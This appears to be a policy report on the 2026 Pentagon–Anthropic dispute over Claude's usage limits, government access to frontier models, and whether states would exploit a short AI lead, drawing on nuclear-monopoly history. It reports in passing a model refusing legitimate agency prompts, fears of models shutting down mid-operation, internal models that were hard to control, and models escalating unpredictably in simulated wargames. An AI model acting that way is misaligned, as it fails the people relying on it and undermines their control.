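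*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

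In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required the Pentagon's wording in every contract for AI services.

Amodei explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

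The Pentagon's main reason was that a private company should not decide how the armed forces may act within the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He was also alarmed that Claude was the only model authorized for classified work. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said his warning to Hegseth about this was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

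A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage limits. An Anthropic executive had once questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating it as indispensable. Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos, but it is unclear whether Hegseth knew.

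Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and American forces used Claude to help choose targets.

The formal designation was dated 3 March. The law Hegseth cited in it defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

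### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin of the District Court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and that the model does not change by itself. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

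On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

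The evidence in San Francisco counters the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off, but a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version instead of the one for national security, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing should catch most such refusals before a model goes into service. The court says the Pentagon and cloud companies independently evaluate each new Claude model, which seems to conflict with Kane and Chaudhry's finding that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own tests.

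On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, so the Pentagon's blacklist was still in force under one law at the start of December, although it had been struck down under the other.

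The administration is divided over its ban on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official restated the ban in September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### How much time the dispute cost

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after Trump's order. The American lead over China also averages seven months. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the phase-out, but it spent that time replacing a model that worked, when its engineers could have been putting newer ones to use.

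A source close to Palantir, Maven's main contractor, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The software around the model was harder to change. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Contractors told Air Force Times that recertifying systems could take months and that some military users were stalling. One contractor said that Pentagon IT staff hated the change because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

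The Pentagon also had no obvious replacement for Claude. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported that xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work, but that Grok might not be an equal substitute. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. In June the Pentagon was still testing all three companies' models, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

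The phase-out may have hurt the Pentagon most by leaving it with an ageing model. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model it has already delivered, so customers get improvements only by installing a new one. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon received any new Claude models during the phase-out. If it did not, a rival seven months behind could by October have built a model as good as the one American planners were still using.

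Work that another model could take over with little change probably lost a few weeks to the dispute, while software built around Claude may have lost most of the seven months.

The government kept some access to Anthropic's newest work throughout the blacklisting. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before any outsider could use it, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with the White House on 17 April. The National Security Agency also reportedly used Mythos after the blacklisting began. The blacklisting therefore harmed the Pentagon's existing systems more than it harmed the government's knowledge of upcoming models.

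### Whether eight suppliers solve the problem

On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say Trump's memorandum of 5 June requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology. They accept that private companies should not set such policy, but object that the Pentagon is now favouring suppliers that impose fewer limits when it lacks the capacity to check what any of them deliver.

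With eight suppliers, a quarrel with one company should no longer threaten all classified AI work. But the government may still be unable to use the best model:

usable lead = national lead − gap between the leading American model and the best one the government can use

Suppose the leading American company is seven months ahead of China and two months ahead of the second American company. If the US government falls out with the leader and has to rely on the second company, its usable lead over China is five months. If the leader is only three months ahead of China, the government's usable lead is one month. In practice the loss may be smaller, because the top American companies are often close together, as OpenAI and Anthropic were on simulated cyberattacks.

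A contract with a second supplier does not make its model ready to use. To switch in days, the Pentagon would have to connect at least two models to the same data, test both and train people on both before any dispute began. This would cost more in ordinary times and add to the workload of the Pentagon's few testers.

Several companies could also object to the same use. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but some of those vendors' employees share the concerns. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. AFPI says its brief was the only one on the government's side in the Washington case. Staff opinion can change what a company is willing to sell, as it did when Google left Maven.

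### When companies slow down or hold back

A company can also change the length of a lead without a dispute with anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in AI capabilities research, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

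If Anthropic were the only company keeping the United States ahead, a six-week training delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Other American companies are still training models, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so the national loss should be much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

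The 14-day wait matters most if AI is speeding up AI research. A company that finishes a frontier model every four to six months would spend 8 to 12 percent of each cycle waiting, though it would lose less than that because its researchers could still use the previous model. If the cycle shortened to one month, the wait would take up nearly half of it.

Companies may also keep their best models entirely to themselves. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it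 safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Withholding a model can lengthen a national lead by blocking distillation, but the government benefits only if it has access. Suppose China would normally match a new American model in seven months, but would need nine if the company kept it private for the first four:

| What the company does | When the government gets the model | When China matches it | Government's usable lead |
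|---|---|---|---|
| Releases it at once | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
| Withholds it for four months | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Withholds it for four months | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a government might welcome secrecy from a company that co-operates with it and fear secrecy from one that does not. A company that used its private model to build the next one could also move further ahead of its own government with each new model.

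Still, a company has good reasons to hold back. If a state obtained a model that its developers could not control, the state would face the same problem, probably with fewer people who understood it.

### What the government could do to get models sooner

Washington could ask companies for early access to their models, put evaluators inside the companies, compel them to supply the models, or set up a state-run project. The delays below are rough estimates.

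| Option | Legal basis | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreement | A contract with a willing company | Weeks to agree, then access before release |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company's consent, or a new law | Weeks with consent, probably a year or more by law |
| Defense Production Act order | A 1950 law on supplies for national defence | Days to issue, six months or more to settle in court |
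| State-run project | New legislation and funding | Years |

Early-access agreements already exist. In August 2024 the government's AI testing institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements cover testing, so the military would need broader terms to use a model in an operation. Elbaum's proposal for a period of exclusive Pentagon access would provide those terms, but each week of exclusivity would cost a company sales. The company could also decline to renew the agreement when it ended.

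Evaluators working inside a company could tell officials about a model long before its release. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, but only because the company let it. Amodei has proposed legislation that would place evaluators in all the leading laboratories. Companies may object that giving more people access increases the risk of leaks. Developers might also be less open with evaluators about what their models can do if the findings went straight to military planners.

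The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. It is much less clear that the act lets him dictate what a company makes. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms, and that a model retrained without them would be a new product. The government could have answered that it wanted the same Claude it was already using. Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic instead of using the act, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

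Anthropic's lawsuits give some idea of how long such a case would take. The first judgment came after five and a half months and the second after six and a half, even though the Washington court had agreed to move quickly. A company might have to obey in the meantime, since the Washington court let the blacklist stand during the case. But excluding a company is easier than making it co-operate. The government can seize a finished model, but it would still need willing engineers to build the next one, and some might resign.

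The act may be more useful for finding out what companies have. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new version could cover models that companies keep for internal use, although it would give the government information and not the models.

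A state-run project would give the government the most control and take the longest. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so Congress would probably have to pass a law, pay the companies for anything the government took and fund the work. The Manhattan Project needed almost three years from the Army's takeover to the first nuclear test. An AI project could start from existing models, but it would still need classified computing facilities, which are slow to accredit. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that rivals might respond to such a project with sabotage or force. A state-run project is therefore a poor way to exploit an existing lead, though it might help a government control later ones.

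On 4 October Trump announced a less drastic step, a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. The task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

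With an intelligence chief in charge, the task force could help officials learn about new models sooner and settle disagreements like the one over Anthropic. But a presidential task force has no legal power over companies beyond what Congress has given the president and the agencies. It could recommend using the Defense Production Act but could not remove the doubts about the act's scope.

### China's access to its companies' models

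China's government has broader formal powers. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. A company that refused a military request could not expect a court to rule against the Communist Party's leaders the way Judge Lin ruled against Trump and Hegseth.

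Beijing also has a better formal way of learning about new models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so officials may not learn this way about a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. They could still find out through informal contacts or the Party's branches inside companies.

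China's armed forces buy commercial AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes remained important, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were suppliers with no reported state ownership. Reuters found in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's best-known model, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

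This is fast, but a tender records what an armed force wants to buy, and a vehicle shown at a launch event may never reach a unit. None of this evidence measures how long Chinese forces take to start using a new model routinely and well.

Open weights may be a bigger reason for the speed than state direction. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military laboratory can download them without negotiating with anyone. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Open weights also let a military run a model on its own computers and remove the model's safeguards, which would settle most of what Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

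State direction has sometimes slowed Chinese companies. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait until the end of August for permission to open it to everyone. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the model.

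No publicly known case in China resembles Anthropic's refusal. This suggests that China's armed forces spend less time arguing over terms, though a refusal there might never become public. Chinese companies do have a commercial reason to avoid working with the military. In January 2025 the United States put the AI developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist for helping China's military modernise. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights, the armed forces would need the companies' co-operation for each new model, and Beijing might have to compel it with powers that open weights have so far made unnecessary.

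## Whether political leaders would authorize using a short lead

A government can have the best model, trained staff and a workable plan and still decide not to act. Before its leaders attacked or threatened a rival because of a lead in AI, they would have to judge that:

- the lead is real, and their own forces can use it;
- the lead will end;
- acting now is better than waiting;
- the gain is worth whatever the rival does in response.

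Leaders would need confidence in all four of these to start an open war, but little confidence in any of them to authorize spying, because a state loses little if a better model turns out not to help.

### Why a state might fight before it loses its lead

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its rival to grow stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why two states might fight one even though a deal would leave both better off. The rival could promise restraint after it caught up, but nothing would hold it to that promise. Robert Powell built on this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that if power shifts far and fast enough, nothing the rival can offer today makes up for what the leading state will lose later.

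Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years, or 100 points in all. The leading state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now. In a year the rival will have caught up, and each side's chance will be 50 percent. A war settles the dispute for good, and each side loses 10 points by fighting.

value of war now = 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

value of waiting = 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55

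The figure for waiting is generous because it assumes that the rival concedes everything in the first year and that the two sides then split the remaining 90 points evenly. The leader still does better by fighting. Both sides would prefer a peaceful split, with 75 points for the leader and 25 for the rival, to a war, from which the rival expects only 10 points (0.2 × 100 − 10). But after a year the rival could demand half of what was left.

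Small changes in the leader's beliefs can reverse the decision:

| What the leader believes | War now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is real and ends in a year | 70 | 55 |
| The same, but war costs 30 points | 50 | 55 |
| There is only a 40 percent chance that the lead is real | 52 | 55 |
| There is a 60 percent chance that the lead lasts all ten years | 70 | 71 |
| War costs 30 points, and there is a 25 percent chance that the rival overtakes | 50 | 48 |

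Doubt about whether the lead exists makes war less attractive, but doubt about how long it will last can work either way. A government that might stay ahead for years can bargain from strength without fighting, so a standing lead like the American one since 2023 gives it less reason to attack than one brief opportunity would. A government has more reason to attack if it fears being overtaken, perhaps by a model the rival is hiding.

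Hidden programmes can also cause wars by mistake, and AI models are easier to hide than weapons factories. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state may attack because it cannot tell whether its rival is secretly arming, and they apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman warn that the side that is behind might also strike first, perhaps with a limited cyber or conventional attack. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can still win. A rival only a few months behind could still believe that, so a short lead may be safer to hold than a long one.

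### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. If governments readily exploited technical leads they expected to lose, this would have been an obvious time to do it.

The arsenal was tiny for most of that period. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, but its monopoly had ended ten months earlier.

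Some officers wanted to strike first anyway. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the idea reached President Truman. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this, marked the relevant paragraphs for him and noted that the decision was political. In his covering letter, Defence Secretary James Forrestal pointed to proposed legislation that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

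Others preferred threats. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and threaten to destroy its cities if it refused.

Truman adopted neither idea. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Many Americans also believed that their country should never strike first. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force dismissed him. The State Department disowned a speech in which the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, supported "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

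Military planners doubted that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would work. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. According to Gentile, it warned that the bombing might unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Moral objections were therefore not the only thing restraining Truman, because the United States had no convincing way to win a war even with an atomic monopoly.

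American officials also thought they had more time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, predicted in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years, which proved right. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take the Soviet Union as long as 20 years. In July 1949 American intelligence put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet test came about eight weeks later. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA was still circulating the same dates. An official who believed the most likely date would have seen no need to hurry in the last weeks of the monopoly.

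Historians can point to little that the bomb achieved even as a bargaining tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and made no important concessions. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was deliberately stubborn to avoid looking intimidated. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have made both sides more careful in that crisis, though the airlift did more to defeat the blockade.

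Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered it as a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that it had much wider support among officials, officers and commentators. He also argued that worry about the shifting nuclear balance shaped policy after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In the winter of 1950–51, when American forces were weak, Washington avoided a showdown with the Soviet Union. By 1953, after a huge military build-up, it was more willing to risk escalation in Korea.

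The first Soviet atomic test raised fears of war. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the US official Paul Nitze, recounts that he thought war considerably more likely in early 1950 than he had the previous autumn. Yet NSC-68, the strategy paper he was drafting, rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. In September 1953, President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected the idea the following year. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that leaders took the case for preventive war seriously, though they ultimately rejected it.

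### How an AI lead differs from the bomb

A president today would be less certain of having an AI lead than Truman was of the American nuclear monopoly, and might not know when the lead had ended. Truman knew that the United States had the bomb and that the Soviet Union had not tested one. When the Soviets did test one, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces within days, so he quickly learned that the monopoly was over. No comparable signal would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had matched an American model.

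Estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from three to eight months, while the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A shorter lead adds urgency but leaves less time to prepare. The United States has repeatedly renewed its AI lead, whereas the first Soviet nuclear test ended the monopoly permanently. China also already has nuclear weapons, which makes attacking it far more dangerous than attacking the Soviet Union would have been in 1948.

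Other differences make an AI lead easier to use. Truman could do little with an atomic bomb except drop it or threaten to. A better AI model can help a government steal documents, break into networks or negotiate, and the government can keep most of that secret. The history of the American atomic monopoly is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders would authorize covert action, though it is good evidence about whether they would authorize open war.

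### Approval for force and cyber operations in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have claimed that they can order limited attacks without Congress's prior approval, and courts have mostly refused to intervene. The law therefore does more to limit a long war than to delay a first strike, and a state exploiting a short lead might do most of the damage before the 60 days ended.

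Cyber operations need fewer approvals. Until 2018, several departments had to agree on an operation, but that year President Trump let the defence secretary approve many operations directly. Congress also passed a law that year that treats secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, so they do not need the written presidential finding that a CIA covert action requires. The law also lets the Pentagon respond to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Pentagon generally has to tell Congress about sensitive operations within 48 hours. A decision to destroy Chinese infrastructure would surely still go to the president, but an official who already has the authority might be able to approve spying on a laboratory on their own.

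Officials can sometimes also set up a new organisation without new legislation. Vincent reports that the team building the Autonomous Warfare Command wants legislation, but has told senior leaders that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass it.

### The rules on human judgment in autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

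Senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but a newer law requires it to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon could therefore field a weapon quickly and explain the waiver to Congress afterwards. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version of the review policy added no major new limits on developing such weapons.

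The directive also leaves out much of what a frontier model would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists cyber capabilities and unarmed systems among the exclusions, so an AI agent hacking a rival's network would not need these reviews. Software that picks targets for people to approve is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a system that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right.

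The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the 2023 text and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee's draft defence bill that would put the human-judgment requirement into law, so that a defence secretary could not simply rewrite it.

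Written rules may also slow the Pentagon less than they appear to. Officials told Congress's auditors that AI projects that included target-recognition weapons did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to an October report covered in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### How China decides to use force

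Fewer people in China could block a decision to use force, and no court or opposition party could realistically do so. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 2005 Anti-Secession Law, which covers Taiwan, lets the government and the commission decide to use "non-peaceful means" and report to the legislature afterwards.

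Xi has also tightened his control through purges. By late January 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the six generals who joined the commission with him in 2022. The purges leave fewer people to argue with him, but may leave him with worse information. A general who fears for his career has reason to exaggerate how ready the armed forces are or how capable a Chinese AI model is.

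China's leaders have sometimes decided slowly. Mao Zedong hesitated for weeks in October 1950 before sending troops into Korea, and many of his colleagues opposed it. Thomas Christensen, in *Windows and War* (2006), found that Beijing has been more likely to use force when it thought its position was getting worse, even against stronger opponents. If that pattern holds, China could be more likely to use force when an American lead seems to be growing than when China itself is ahead. But Christensen's cases mostly concern borders and neighbouring countries, and none involves a rival's technology programme.

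### AI advice in decisions for war

AI could speed up authorization by helping leaders with their hardest judgments. It might estimate how far behind a rival is, predict how the rival would respond and compare dozens of plans overnight. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect governments to use AI increasingly in deciding whether to fight. They distinguish systems that advise leaders from automated defences that could start a conflict by themselves, for example if underwater drones from two navies misread each other.

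Erskine and Miller's main worry about AI advice is automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer recommends. A president under time pressure might approve a plan without understanding how the AI arrived at it. They also deny that language models can deliberate or exercise judgment. Many AI researchers would dispute that, but people can defer too much to an adviser whether or not it is capable.

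AI could also slow leaders down. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which compete with one another. Erskine and Miller point out that each might build its own system, so that a president receives conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. Somebody would have to work out why they differed. Leaders also have to justify a war to allies and voters, which is difficult if the case for it rests on a calculation nobody can explain.

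Experiments give some reason for caution. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and the simulated countries had no voters or bereaved families. Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, is more optimistic. She thinks AI could improve commanders' reasoning by narrowing their options and offsetting fatigue.

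AI advice will probably shorten staff work before a decision more than it shortens the decision itself. Even with a better forecast of China's response, a president would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and might take longer if the forecast was frightening.

### How quickly presidents have ordered force

Recent experience suggests that politics is not the slowest step. On 19 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites two days later. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Trump ordered without asking Congress. The larger war with Iran began the following month.

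Decisions about stronger opponents, or larger wars, have taken a more varied course:

| Decision | Time leaders took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | 6 days | Blockade instead of an air strike |
| China's nuclear programme, 1963–64 | More than a year | No attack |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2001–03 | About 16 months from the first planning order | Invasion |
| Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | 9 days from Israel's first attack | Air strikes |

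The Chinese case resembles an AI race most closely, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and was considering whether to stop a rival from acquiring them. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites and had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union about joint action. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that the two presidents differed because Kennedy was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether a country uses a months-long lead may therefore depend on who is in office at the time.

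Trump's quick orders also relied on long preparation. American specialists had studied Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow for about 15 years, and the Air Force already had a bomb designed for such targets. The raid on Maduro followed a naval build-up that began the previous August. Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. American forces have openly struck militants inside nuclear-armed Pakistan, but no president has openly ordered an attack on a nuclear-armed state's own forces.

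A president can approve a prepared strike on a weaker country in days, much faster than the Pentagon can approve a new AI model for its networks, so political approval is not always the slowest step. But a president might take months to decide whether to act against China, or might decide not to. To be able to use a short lead, a government would have to prepare its plan before the lead appeared, and China might notice the preparations.

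## Whether nuclear retaliation limits what a lead can win

An American president can order a strike on Iran within days, but a strike on China could lead to nuclear strikes on American cities. China's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. A lead in AI could give the United States a decisive military advantage over China only if it somehow took that ability away.

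### Three ways to disarm a rival

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this possibility in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that runs a podcast. They named three ways to defeat a second strike:

- destroy the rival's whole arsenal before it can launch;
- disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to launch;
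- intercept the missiles that the rival does launch.

They think AI could help with all three but is unlikely to make any of them reliable enough.

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Missile silos stay in one place, so the hardest targets to find are submarines and the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian missiles.

Submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, and shipping is adding to the background noise. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew can hear the other. AI might find submarines by combining many faint clues, such as sonar signals, the slight magnetic disturbance of a steel hull and wakes detected by radar satellites.

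Specialists in submarine detection doubt that this would be enough. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that better software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines, because a detector that picks up fainter signals also raises more false alarms. New sensors and underwater drones also help the defender. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can easily maintain such equipment and attack intruders. Stefanick expects the submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, improved detection, and did so gradually.

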